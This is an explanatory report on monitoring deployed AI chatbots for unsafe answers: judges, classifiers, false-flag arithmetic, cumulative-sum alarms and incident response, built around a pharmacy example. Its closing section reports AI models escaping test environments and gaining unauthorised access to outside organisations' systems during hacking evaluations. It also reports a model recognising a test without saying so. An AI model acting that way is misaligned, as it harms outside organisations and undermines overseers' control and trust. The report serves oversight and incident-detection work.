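A fixed rule is ordinary code that takes text or numbers from the trace and returns yes or no. The pharmacy's rule might flag every answer that names both warfarin and ibuprofen but doesn't contain the word "bleeding". Such a rule is fast, costs almost nothing to run and always gives the same result for the same text. But it misses an answer that says "your blood thinner" instead of warfarin, and it flags "Don't take ibuprofen with warfarin", which is good advice. Rules work better on an agent's actions, because an order for 1,000 tablets contains a number that code can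 compare with a limit.

Fixed checks can also give false comfort. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) describe an example from their own company's ordering agent for a coffee brand. The automatic gate failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, returned nothing or broke a hard-coded rule. It passed all 100 generated test conversations in one batch, but human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in that batch.

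The company also had a language model judging the conversations, but nobody had connected its scores to the gate. The model wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations, none of which had any effect. It could score only intent, brand voice and personalization. When a customer mentioned a dairy allergy and told the agent to confirm the order anyway, the case was recorded under brand voice.

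### Trained classifiers

A classifier is a model trained on examples labelled safe or unsafe, so it can recognise dangerous wording that nobody thought to list. It takes in text and returns a category, often with a score. If there is a score, the company chooses the threshold for flagging a conversation. A lower threshold catches more breaches but also flags more harmless conversations.

Ready-made classifiers differ widely in how much data they were trained on and how many harmful answers they detect. *TRACE* (2026) lists some trained on about 10,500 examples and others trained on 1.19 million. In tests reported in *RealGuard* (2026), Llama Guard 4 detected 53% of harmful answers and Roblox Guard 1.0 detected 86%.

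The pharmacy didn't write the rules these classifiers learned, and most of the classifiers in *TRACE* don't accept a user's own risk categories. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) tested how well models judge images when the written policy changes. Llama Guard 4 was correct about 51% of the time, hardly better than guessing, and the general-purpose model GPT-5.4 about 68% of the time. The pharmacy could train its own classifier, but its chatbot normally produces only 10 unsafe conversations a day to train on, and someone would have to find them first.

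### Language models with written criteria

A language model acting as judge reads the conversation and the criteria, and ideally the documents a pharmacist would consult. It returns a verdict and usually an explanation. It can work out that "my blood thinner" means warfarin. The company can change a rule by editing a sentence in the criteria.

The Mayo Clinic study is unusually relevant because it used real patients' conversations. Physicians and then the judge classified the same 1,285 exchanges. The judge flagged 322 of the 357 answers the physicians considered wrong, a sensitivity of 90.2%, and passed 878 of the 928 they considered right, a specificity of 94.6%. (Collaco and colleagues swap these two figures because they treat a correct answer as the thing to detect.) Half of the 50 false flags were for answers the judge rated as incomplete or not specific enough. The judge and the chatbot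 ran on the same model, which may have influenced the result.

Another medical judge was much too strict. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (Afrasyab, 2026) used a small OpenAI model to look for answers that were overconfident given the evidence. On a set chosen to include more bad answers, the model caught all six that most of the physicians called unsafe, but it passed only 55% of the safe ones. A second judge, from Anthropic, disagreed with it on a third of 3,534 responses, nearly always because only the first judge had flagged them. When the physicians could decide such a case, they always sided with the second judge. The study is small, and the author's consultancy paid for it.

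Other judges are too lenient. In *Validation Bias in Large Language Model Responses to Cancer Treatment Queries* (2026), the judge rated 69% of 88 conversations as strong, while medically trained reviewers rated 48% as strong after resolving their disagreements. All four judges in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) were more permissive than the stricter of two clinicians. A company therefore can't predict which way its judge will err.

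A judge of this kind that reads one answer at a time can also miss danger that builds up over a conversation. OpenAI notes that signs of risk can be spread across many messages. However, Williams and colleagues found that language models were better at detecting missing information than irrelevant additions. This is encouraging for the pharmacy, because the faulty edit results in a missing warning.

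### Human reviewers

A pharmacist can read the whole trace, look up the customer's prescriptions and call her. Other people treat the pharmacist's verdict as ground truth, but experts often disagree. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that clinicians rating answers about mental health agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time.

*TAF-MED* (2026), which tested chatbots on users who planned to treat themselves, found much better agreement between two physicians. Its judge also matched the physicians' final labels well on clear cases, scoring about 0.95 or more out of 1 on a measure that combines misses and false flags, but it scored 0.58 on borderline answers.

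| Study | Judge and experts | Two experts |
|---|---|---|
| *TAF-MED* | 94.3% agreement with the experts' final labels | 92.2% |
| *Validation Bias in Large Language Model Responses to Cancer Treatment Queries*, safety guidance only | 65.9% with one, 76.1% with the other | 56.8% |
| Williams and colleagues, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect | 0.22 on average | 0.32 on average |

In the first two studies, the judge agreed with the experts at least as well as they agreed with each other. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of 134 studies, found moderate to strong agreement with experts in many settings, but agreement varied widely between tasks, criteria and models.

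Human reviewers can also be careless. Afrasyab discarded one physician's ratings of 90 answers because 79 of the explanations were almost identical and the physician had called 88% of the answers unsafe, compared with 6% in an earlier set. In a study covered by *Artificial Authority*, a language model caught clinical errors that the human reviewers had missed. The Mayo Clinic used a sensible safeguard. Two physicians judged each exchange separately, then discussed any disagreement, with a third joining if necessary.

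### Why most flags are false

A judge with a better specificity than the Mayo Clinic's would still be wrong about nearly everything it flagged at the pharmacy. Suppose it has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. On a normal day, with 10 unsafe conversations in 100,000, it produces:

- 10 × 90% = 9 correct flags
- 99,990 × 1% ≈ 1,000 false flags

That makes about 1,009 flags, of which 9 are correct. The judge rarely flags a harmless conversation, but there are so many harmless ones that its false flags far outnumber the real breaches.

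OpenAI estimates that 0.01% of ChatGPT messages show possible signs of a psychosis or mania emergency. It compares finding them to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. When a disease is that rare, even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

After the faulty edit, unsafe conversations increase fivefold, and the judge's correct flags rise from 9 to 45. The judge still produces about 1,000 false flags, so the daily total on the dashboard rises only from 1,009 to about 1,045. Chance alone typically moves that total up or down by about 32.

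With the Mayo Clinic's specificity of 94.6%, the pharmacy would get about 5,400 flags a day. The actual number would probably be lower, because many of the pharmacy's customers ask about opening hours, which few judges would flag, and because the Mayo Clinic's physicians counted unhelpful answers as wrong. The company has to measure specificity on its own conversations.

### Why a second judge helps less than it should

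The obvious remedy is to pass the flagged conversations to a second judge. If it has the same quality and makes its mistakes independently, it keeps 8 of the 9 real breaches and only 10 of the 1,000 false flags. A pharmacist could read the remaining 18 conversations in under 20 minutes, and the faulty edit would stand out. It would not if the second judge repeated half of the first one's false flags:

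| | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe conversations | 10 | 50 |
| Flags from the first judge | 1,009 (9 right) | 1,045 (45 right) |
| Flags left by an independent second judge | 18 (8 right) | 50 (40 right) |
| Flags left if it repeats half of the false ones | 508 (8 right) | 540 (40 right) |

Judges make the same mistakes because the same conversations mislead them and because language models are trained on much of the same text. For example, a customer may have agreed a combination of medicines with her doctor without telling the chatbot. That information is missing from the conversation, so both judges will flag the chatbot's answer as unsafe.

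*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies.

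Judging shows the same pattern. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compares language models with Jev, a classifier-like judge that returns only probabilities, on benchmarks with human verdicts on essays, chatbot replies and other texts. Where Jev was most confidently wrong, 96% of the language models' verdicts repeated its error, compared with about 50% if the errors had been independent. Sending Jev's uncertain cases to a language model improved on the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points, so the main benefit was lower cost.

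Adding more judges doesn't necessarily solve the problem. When Williams and colleagues combined several models into a jury, the jury matched the clinicians on five of the 11 criteria instead of four. Almost every model gave nearly all of the roughly 3,000 responses a perfect score for avoiding demographic bias, although some clinicians saw bias in them. Disagreement between judges can't expose that kind of mistake because, as *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out, models that consistently make the same error don't contradict each other.

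A second judge is more useful if it has different information from the first. At the pharmacy, it could look up each pair of medicines in the interactions database, while the first judge reads only the conversation.

A model's provider can also read the model's internal activity. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a digest of research, reports that combining small classifiers trained on this activity with ordinary ones can reduce both cost and errors. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic trained one language model to describe this activity in words and another to rebuild the activity from the description. A later issue of the digest reports that, in an audit before release, these descriptions revealed that Claude Opus 4.6 had recognised a test without saying so.

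### Working back from flags to breaches

If the company knows how often its judge errs, it can in principle calculate the true rate of breaches from the flagged rate. Flags come from two sources, breaches that the judge caught and harmless conversations that it flagged by mistake:

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving this for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

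Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for language-model judges. The company estimates sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set of conversations that people have already labelled. At the pharmacy, the flagged rate is 1.0089%, so the formula gives (0.010089 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.0001, or 10 in 100,000, which is the true rate.

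Unfortunately, this works only because the example assumes that the company knows the specificity exactly. Here is what happens if the company assumes 99% and is wrong by a tenth of a percentage point:

| Real specificity | Flags a day | Estimated breaches a day (really 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 98.9% | 1,109 | 122 |
| 99.0% | 1,009 | 10 |
| 99.1% | 909 | −102 |

The formula's numerator is the difference between two almost equal numbers, so a small error in either causes a large error in the result. A calibration set of 1,000 harmless conversations would measure specificity only to within about 0.6 percentage points, leaving an uncertainty of roughly 700 breaches a day. Reducing this to five a day would take about 19 million labelled conversations.

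The correction works much better when breaches are common. In the Mayo Clinic study, where 28% of answers were wrong, a specificity error of a tenth of a percentage point would change the estimate by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Even then, the judge has to be good. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the formula's denominator is small, as it is for a judge that does little better than chance.

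The formula also assumes that the judge's error rates stay the same. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used the correction to compare scientific reviews, calls this assumption plausible but untested for some of its data. At the pharmacy, the faulty edit makes answers shorter, and the judge may make different mistakes on short answers. The correction fails for a judge that never flags anything, like the ordering agent's gate, because Zhang and colleagues could have got zero flags from a perfect agent or a terrible one.

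The pharmacy can avoid most of this trouble by having a pharmacist check the flags that remain after the second judge. If the two judges are independent and each has 90% sensitivity, both will flag 81% of breaches. If the pharmacist confirms 8 breaches in a day, the estimated total is 8 / 0.81, or about 10. False flags no longer affect the estimate, but it still depends on knowing what share of breaches the judges miss.

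### Checking conversations that nobody flagged

Flags don't show which unsafe answers the judge missed, so people also have to read a random sample of unflagged conversations. Mixing in some flagged ones and hiding the judge's verdicts, as Afrasyab did, helps keep reviewers from simply agreeing with the software.

A clean sample proves less than one might expect. If a fraction r of unflagged conversations are unsafe, the chance of finding none in a sample of n is (1 − r)^n. That chance falls to 5% when r is about 3/n, so a clean sample of n rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above roughly 3/n. For the pharmacy's 99,000 unflagged conversations a day, this means:

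| Conversations read, all safe | Highest plausible rate of missed breaches | Missed breaches a day |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 990 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 99 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

The first judge misses one breach a day, but no practical audit could confirm a number that low. Reading even 300 conversations takes five hours at a minute each.

An audit is still worth doing because it can reveal a category of breach that nobody wrote a rule for. If the chatbot gave bad advice about children's doses in 1% of conversations and the judge checked only for drug interactions, a sample of 300 conversations would have a 95% chance of including at least one case. Human reviewers found the ordering agent's defects this way.

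Reviewers can learn more by concentrating on risky conversations. About 2,000 conversations a day mention two medicines. If reviewers checked 300 unflagged ones from that group and found no breaches, they could estimate that the software misses at most about 20 a day there. That sample wouldn't measure missed breaches in the other 98,000 conversations, so the company needs to sample both groups. Rao and colleagues list the right balance between automated and human-checked monitoring as an open question.

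### Test questions on a schedule

Software can ask the pharmacy's live chatbot about warfarin every hour, without waiting for a customer to do so. These tests use the same website, instructions and servers as customers' chats. The answers are easier to judge than answers to unexpected questions because a pharmacist has already written down what a safe answer must include. The tests also involve no private data.

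Detecting a rare fault takes many test questions. Anthropic's routing fault of August 2025 initially affected 0.8% of requests to one model, and a tester would need to send about 375 questions to have a 95% chance of encountering such a fault (1 − 0.992^375 ≈ 95%). This assumes that each question has an independent chance of reaching a faulty server. Anthropic's system tended to keep sending a user to the same kind of server, so 375 questions from one test account might all have missed the fault. A tester who encountered the fault might also not notice it, because a misrouted request could still get a good answer.

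Finding an unsafe answer takes fewer questions if they are of a kind that often gets one. After the pharmacy's edit, 5 in 10,000 conversations are unsafe, but among those that mention two medicines the rate is 40 in 2,000, or 2%. About 150 questions that mention two medicines give a 95% chance of at least one unsafe answer, compared with about 6,000 questions drawn from all of the chatbot's traffic.

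For the same reason, OpenAI measures real use but also runs structured tests of difficult mental-health conversations. It picks cases that are likely to make the model fail, and warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. The pharmacy's test results would likewise show whether the chatbot had become worse at handling risky questions, but not how many customers had received bad advice.

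Scheduled tests find only the problems that somebody thought to test for. The company can cover more problems by replaying questions that customers asked. The same later issue of *AI Safety at the Frontier* reports that replaying real conversations also measures misbehavior more accurately. But the company has to store and reuse customers' messages to do this, so the tests lose their privacy advantage.

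## When should the numbers raise an alarm, and what should follow?

An alarm should go off when a count rises more than chance can easily explain. Whether the pharmacy's faulty edit would set off the alarm depends mostly on which count the software tracks.

When rare events happen independently, their daily total typically differs from its average by about the square root of that average, a distance called the standard deviation. The table applies this rule to the pharmacy's daily flags from the first judge and to the flags that remain after a second judge rereads them.

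| Flags from | Before | After | Standard deviation | Rise in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First judge | 1,009 | 1,045 | √1,009 ≈ 32 | 36 / 32 ≈ 1.1 |
| Independent second judge | 18 | 50 | √18 ≈ 4.2 | 32 / 4.2 ≈ 7.5 |
| Second judge that repeats half of the false flags | 508 | 540 | √508 ≈ 22.5 | 32 / 22.5 ≈ 1.4 |

The first judge's count rises by 36 or more by chance on about one normal day in eight, so a rise of that size would not prompt an investigation. A rise of 7.5 standard deviations almost never happens by chance.

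Real counts vary more than this, even as a rate per 100,000 conversations, because the mix of questions changes from day to day. The company should therefore calculate the standard deviation from several of its own normal weeks.

### Fixed thresholds

The simplest alarm goes off whenever the count passes a set number. Naveed and colleagues found that practitioners rely heavily on such thresholds. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft monitor that reports a serious incident if more than 4% of calls to a service fail within 60 minutes. That threshold suits outages but is too high to catch the pharmacy's faulty edit, which makes about two conversations an hour unsafe. The pharmacy has about 4,200 conversations an hour, and 4% of them would be about 167.

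Factories commonly set the alarm threshold at three standard deviations above the average. For the first judge, that is about 1,104 flags a day. After the edit, the count would exceed this threshold only about one day in 30, and the chatbot would give about 1,200 extra unsafe answers before the alarm went off. A threshold of two standard deviations would catch the fault in about five days on average, but it would also cause a false alarm about every six weeks.

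With the independent second judge, the same three-standard-deviation rule would set off an alarm at 32 flags. The count would almost certainly reach that on the first full day, and a false alarm would occur about once in 500 days. The software could also check a running total of the past 24 hours instead of waiting for midnight. That total would typically reach 32 about ten hours after the edit, but checking more often would also increase the chance of a false alarm.

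Many teams struggle to choose an alert threshold. Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2024) interviewed 18 machine-learning engineers for *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production*. One said that "no one knows how to set those predicate values", meaning the conditions that trigger an alert. Others said that when the engineer who had set the limits left, nobody could interpret them. Some teams avoid part of the problem by committing to a minimum standard, such as 95% accuracy, and treating anything below it as broken. The pharmacy could decide that more than 2 confirmed breaches in 10,000 conversations is unacceptable, whatever the rate in a normal week.

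### Adding up small excesses

A fixed threshold forgets yesterday. If the count is slightly high for nine days running, each day looks normal, although nine such days together would be unusual. The cumulative sum method, which the statistician E. S. Page devised for industrial quality control, keeps a running total of the excess:

S today = max(0, S yesterday + today's count − allowance)

The alarm goes off when S passes a limit. The allowance is a little above the normal average, so in ordinary times S keeps falling back to zero, and the "max" stops it from going below zero and building up credit that would hide a later rise. According to the textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, the margin above the average is generally half the rise one wants to detect quickly. To detect a rise of one standard deviation, or 32 flags, the pharmacy adds 16 to 1,009 and gets an allowance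 of 1,025. Suppose it sets the limit at five standard deviations, or 160. With invented daily counts that average 1,045 after the edit, the method runs like this:

| Day | First judge's flags | Flags minus 1,025 | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two days before the edit | 1,031 | 6 | 6 |
| One day before | 988 | −37 | 0 |
| Day 1 after the edit | 1,052 | 27 | 27 |
| Day 2 | 1,018 | −7 | 20 |
| Day 3 | 1,079 | 54 | 74 |
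| Day 4 | 1,034 | 9 | 83 |
| Day 5 | 1,001 | −24 | 59 |
| Day 6 | 1,063 | 38 | 97 |
| Day 7 | 1,040 | 15 | 112 |
| Day 8 | 1,071 | 46 | 158 |
| Day 9 | 1,049 | 24 | 182 (alarm) |

No single day in the table comes near the fixed threshold of 1,104. S was last at zero on the day before the edit, so the team should start looking for the cause in whatever changed just after that.

Choosing the limit means trading faster detection against fewer false alarms. The software company SAS publishes a table of average waiting times. Some of its values appear below, for a rise of exactly one standard deviation. The columns for the limit in flags and for the harm apply these figures to the pharmacy.

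| Limit in standard deviations | Limit in flags | Average days between false alarms | Average days to detect the rise | Extra unsafe conversations by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64 | 39 | 4.5 | 178 |
| 3 | 96 | 118 | 6.4 | 256 |
| 4 | 128 | 335 | 8.4 | 335 |
| 5 | 160 | 931 | 10.4 | 415 |
| 6 | 192 | 2,553 | 12.4 | 495 |

Each step down the table adds two days of delay and makes false alarms roughly three times rarer. A company can therefore greatly reduce false alarms by accepting a small delay, though at the pharmacy each step also means about 80 more unsafe conversations.

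JMP, a maker of statistics software, compares the cumulative sum with the three-standard-deviation threshold, using versions of both that also detect falls. After a rise of one standard deviation, the fixed threshold takes an average of 44 days to raise an alarm, while the cumulative sum takes 10.4. The cumulative sum also raises fewer false alarms. After a rise of three standard deviations, the fixed threshold is slightly faster, taking 2 days against 2.6. The pharmacy would therefore benefit from running both, a fixed threshold for sudden large faults and a cumulative sum for small lasting ones. Detecting falls is also useful because a sudden drop in flags may mean that the judge or the recording software has stopped working.

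In *Quantifying input data drift in medical machine learning models by detecting change-points*, Prathapan, Samala and colleagues, from the US Food and Drug Administration and elsewhere, tested the method on an AI system that looks for cancer in mammograms. They simulated a clinic that starts filtering noise out of its images, which shifted the system's specificity by about 1.6 standard deviations. With a limit of five, the method detected the shift in about four days on average, with some 990 days between false alarms. In another simulation, the shift was only 0.6 standard deviations, and raising the allowance from 0.6 to 1 standard deviation increased the average delay from about 27 days to 184.

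Results can be much less tidy with many diseases and smaller groups of patients. *KAISEN* (2026), a study of software that predicts patients' risk of disease, introduced a fault in each of 48 simulated runs and varied the limit. With a limit of four standard deviations, the method caught 41 of the 48 faults and raised 59 false alarms. Doubling the limit cut the false alarms to 11, but the method caught three fewer faults, and the average delay for the rest rose from about 1.5 batches of data to 2.9. Waiting times like those in SAS's table assume that the company knows its normal average and standard deviation exactly, and a team with a few weeks of records doesn't.

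*AIM-CU*, a tool for monitoring medical AI, can do these calculations. The user enters an acceptable false alarm rate, and the tool works out the settings and the likely detection delay.

### Faults that vanish in the average

Suppose 2% of the pharmacy's customers write in Spanish, and a bad translation in the instructions makes 1% of the answers they get unsafe. They would then get 20 unsafe answers a day instead of the usual one every five days. The first judge's total would rise from 1,009 to 1,027 flags a day, about half a standard deviation, which no reasonable threshold would catch. On a chart of Spanish conversations alone, flags would rise from 20 to 38 a day, or four standard deviations.

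The same applies to software versions, server routes and groups of users, such as parents asking about children's doses. One fault at Anthropic at first affected only 0.8% of requests to one model, which were sent to the wrong servers. A chart for each slice also shows where to look, because a rise confined to one route is unlikely to come from the instructions that all routes share. Several engineers whom Shankar and colleagues interviewed diagnosed faults this way, dividing the data until they found the customers who were getting bad results.

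Slices multiply quickly. Two versions, five routes, four languages and five groups of users make 200 combinations. SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)* gives the false-alarm rate for one chart with limits three standard deviations above and below the average. Chance crosses each limit with a probability of 0.00135 a day, so the chart raises a false alarm on 0.27% of days, or once in 370. For 200 charts, the expected number is

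200 × 0.0027 = 0.54 false alarms a day

or about one every two days. That makes 197 a year. If the chatbot has two real faults in the same year, about 1 alarm in 100 is real, and the team is back to the problem it had with the judge's flags.

The company could widen the limits. To get only one false alarm a year from all 200 charts, it would have to set them at about 4.35 standard deviations. The chance of catching the Spanish fault on its first day would then drop from about three in four to two in five. An extra delay of a day or two may be acceptable for that fault, but no setting works well for slices with only a handful of conversations a day.

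It helps more to page someone for alarms on the chart of all conversations and to put alarms from the 200 smaller charts on a list that an engineer reads each morning. A chart that stays on the list three days in a row deserves attention, since the same chart is rarely flagged three times by chance.

### When the judge changes instead of the chatbot

A rise in flags can also come from the judge. If the judge's specificity falls from 99% to 98.9%, perhaps because its provider has updated the model, the total rises by 100 flags a day, nearly three times the rise caused by the faulty edit. The alarm would go off within days, although the chatbot's answers were as safe as before. An increase in specificity is worse because it can hide a real problem. If specificity rose to 99.1% in the same week as the edit, the total would fall by about 64 flags a day, and the chatbot would appear to be getting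 safer.

To tell the two apart, the company can run the judge every day on the same set of, say, 10,000 harmless conversations. A new random sample each day would produce about 100 false flags, give or take 10, so a change of 10 would be hard to distinguish from chance. A fixed set removes that variation, and ten new flags stand out if the judge otherwise gives the same results each day. The company should also mark every change to the judge on the chart, as it does for the chatbot.

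An independent second judge absorbs most of the error. It would pass about 1 of the 100 extra false flags.

### Tests for drift

Many monitoring products also test whether customers' questions have changed. Naveed and colleagues name two common methods, both of which compare recent data with data from a reference period.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test works on numbers, such as question length. It compares the share of questions up to each length in the two periods and takes the largest gap. If 40% of questions had at most ten words in May and 55% do now, the largest gap is at least 15 percentage points. The Jensen–Shannon measure can compare shares of categories, such as topics. It runs from 0 for identical shares to 1 for no overlap. If hay fever falls from 10% of questions to 1% while flu rises from 1% to 10%, and nothing else changes, the result is about 0.06.

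Neither number says anything about safety. The pharmacy's faulty edit changed the answers and left the questions alone, so a test on questions would find nothing. A test on the length of answers would go off immediately, but the team had asked for shorter answers and would expect that. Conversely, the winter switch from hay fever to flu is drift, and the chatbot may handle both subjects equally well. In the mammogram simulation, the drift raised specificity from 0.837 to 0.876, so fewer healthy women would have had a false alarm. (The researchers didn't measure whether the system also missed more cancers, because their data contained too few.)

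At a large company with 100,000 questions in each period, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test treats a gap of just 0.6 percentage points as statistically significant. Customers' questions probably differ by that much between any Monday and Tuesday, so the company also needs to decide what size of change matters.

Drift tests are more useful for deciding when to check the judge. If questions about a new weight-loss drug go from nothing to 5% of traffic, nobody knows how well the judge handles them, so a pharmacist should label a sample.

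### One case can be enough

Some breaches are so dangerous that a single one should raise an alarm, even if the overall rate hasn't risen. If the chatbot tells a parent to give a baby ten times the right dose of paracetamol, someone at the company has to know within minutes, because a phone call might still prevent the harm.

With over 1,000 flags a day, the company can't page someone for each one. It needs a separate, much narrower judge for a short list of severe breaches. Even with 99.99% specificity, that judge would send ten false pages a day, and reducing that to one would require 99.999%. Precise rules can come close to that specificity for some breaches, such as a dose above a fixed maximum for a stated age. For vaguer breaches, such as encouraging self-harm, a second judge can check each flag within seconds before anyone is paged.

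### What too many alarms do to people

Alert fatigue is the tendency to ignore alerts after too many false ones. One engineer told Shankar and colleagues, "You typically ignore most alerts", and guessed that 90% of them needed no immediate action. The engineer could remember only one alert in several years worth getting up for at night. At another company, new engineers tended to panic during their first two turns on call because they couldn't tell which alerts mattered, so they shadowed a colleague until they knew the patterns.

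Some teams silenced alerts, which can hide a real decline. Experienced engineers preferred to keep the alerts and filter them by eye, since even a false alert can carry information about the system. One company was building a model to predict which alerts were worth showing, based on how often engineers had acted on that kind before. The model would reduce the number of unhelpful alerts, but it could also learn to hide a rare and serious one that engineers had never needed to act on before.

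These are the recollections of a few engineers, and none of them counted the faults they missed through fatigue. Chen and colleagues give firmer numbers from Microsoft's records for 2020 to 2024. Of the generative AI incidents that monitors reported, 11.0% were false alarms, compared with 3.8% for the company's other cloud services. The monitors also missed more incidents, leaving people to report 38.3% of those in generative AI, compared with 13.7% elsewhere. Moving a threshold can't fix both problems, because reducing one worsens the other. Better measurements can, and the pharmacy's second judge is an example. Most of the serious incidents in the study involved slow or failed services and only 14.5% involved bad output, so the figures for unsafe answers could be different.

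### After the alarm

A single attendee at NIST's workshops complained that the plan for handling an anomaly is unclear. Rao and colleagues present this as part of a general lack of guidance on responding to incidents. Nobody seems to have measured how many teams have no plan, but such guidance is easier to find now than it was at the time of the workshops.

A response plan should first name the person responsible. Six of the engineers interviewed by Shankar and colleagues described a rota in which one person at a time, usually for a week or two, is responsible for a model and opens a ticket for every fault. That person also needs the authority to act. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), written mainly for security teams, makes an "incident commander" accountable for declaring an incident and for taking a model offline, and engineers carry out the decision.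 Without such a rule, a pharmacist on duty on a Saturday might spend the day looking for a manager who is allowed to switch the chatbot off.

The plan should also say in advance how serious each kind of alarm is. The framework suggests judging incidents by severity, by how far the damage could spread, by legal exposure and by the effect on patients or customers. The pharmacy's version might be:

| Level | Example | Response |
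|---|---|---|
| Severe | One answer that could kill someone | Page the pharmacist and engineer on duty at any hour; either may switch off the feature |
| Serious | The cumulative sum for all conversations passes its limit | Confirm and act the same day |
| Minor | One slice or a drift test crosses its limit | Review the next working morning |

Next, someone has to confirm that the problem is real. If the system uses two independent judges, a pharmacist can read the day's 50 remaining flags in under an hour and will find about 40 breaches instead of the usual 8. If it uses only the first judge, the pharmacist could read a random 100 of its flags, of which about four will be breaches after the faulty edit, compared with one normally. If the judge has only become stricter, the share of real breaches will be no higher than usual.

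Meanwhile, the engineer compares the start of the rise with a list of recent changes. The alert itself can help, as when a breakdown of the errors in one Microsoft alert pointed to expired passwords in an application. Chen and colleagues also found that engineers resolved incidents faster when the alert came with a written guide to that kind of fault. Teams probably write guides for familiar faults, which are easier to fix anyway, so the guides may explain only part of the difference.

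If the rise began with an edit that is easy to undo, the team should undo it before looking for the cause. Microsoft's engineers rolled back changes in 15.2% of the serious incidents and fixed the code in only 7.6%, because a fix takes longer. A rollback requires an older version that still works, but the provider may have retired the old model. Five of the interviewed engineers therefore kept an older or simpler model ready as a fallback.

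A complete shutdown is seldom necessary. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) rates systems by whether a company can see what they are doing and whether it can stop or change them. A company that can stop its system but can't see what it is doing tends to shut down too much. At the pharmacy, about 2,000 conversations a day mention two medicines, including 40 of the 50 unsafe conversations. Referring those customers to a pharmacist would prevent four-fifths of the harm and leave the chatbot running for the other 98%.

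The customers who have already received bad advice still have it. In the nine days before the alarm, the chatbot gave about 450 unsafe answers. Staff can search the stored conversations for the pattern and start with the most dangerous combinations and the most recent dates, since those customers may still be taking the tablets. The company can't reach people who used the chatbot without logging in, except through a notice on the website. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends having such messages approved in advance, which saves arguing over the wording while customers wait. (Some laws also require a report to the authorities by a deadline.)

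Then the team turns the failure into a test. Ten of the 18 engineers said they add live failures to the data they use to check new versions. At one company, every failed prediction went into a queue that three people reviewed together once a week. The pharmacy can add the questions that led to missing warnings to the set it runs before every edit. It can bring back the shorter instructions once they pass, perhaps with an added line that says never to cut a warning.

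Quick patches need more care. Shankar and colleagues describe teams that responded to each fault by adding another filter or special rule, which was faster than retraining the model. The rules piled up, and engineers became afraid to remove them even after the model had improved, because nobody knew what removing them would break.

Finally, the team has to check that the repair worked, using the same statistics it used to find the fault. With the second judge, the count should be back near 18 after one full day. With the first judge alone, a fall of 36 flags is as hard to see as the rise was, and the team may have to wait more than a week to be sure.

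## Has monitoring found harm that nobody had reported?

Monitoring has found unreported harm, but the clearest examples come from searches of old records weeks or months after the event, and the incidents arose in testing rather than customer use. It is harder to say whether monitoring finds harm sooner than complaints do. A proper comparison would measure how long teams running similar AI systems, with and without monitoring, take to notice the same kinds of fault. Single cases can't settle the question, because a company that finds a fault in its own logs seldom learns when users would have complained.

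In the Microsoft records that Chen and colleagues studied, automatic monitors reported about 62% of the generative AI incidents and people reported the rest. But few of the serious incidents involved bad output, and these shares don't show how many days earlier the monitors caught incidents than people would have.

### Anthropic's searches of its own records

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic began searching its own records two days later. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it reviewed 141,006 test runs and by the next day had found three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' real systems. All three happened during tests of the models' hacking skills.

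Nobody had complained in the roughly three months since the earliest incidents, in April, and the two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach at first had not noticed anything. The search took about a day, but it began only because of another company's announcement, and the evidence had been in storage all along. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that before July the company monitored some high-risk tests as they ran but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

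Sampling was unlikely to find these incidents, which involved only six of 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500. A random 1% sample would have had a 6% chance of including at least one of them, and a 10% sample would have had a 47% chance.

The full search also missed a fourth incident, from January. To save time, Anthropic had relied on an AI agent to search the transcripts, and the agent overlooked a set in which Claude also had internet access. Staff came across that set, which contained the incident, in August while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. A better judge would not have caught the incident, because nobody had given the judge those transcripts.

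Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%) to Claude for review. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

Finding all four known incidents is only limited evidence that the search would catch others. A search that catches half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time (0.5^4). Its designers also knew about the four in advance, so it may do worse on other kinds of incident, and it could find only incidents that left signs of internet access. All of this comes from Anthropic's own account, but METR has agreed to investigate independently, initially for eight weeks.

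### Would live monitoring have caught them?

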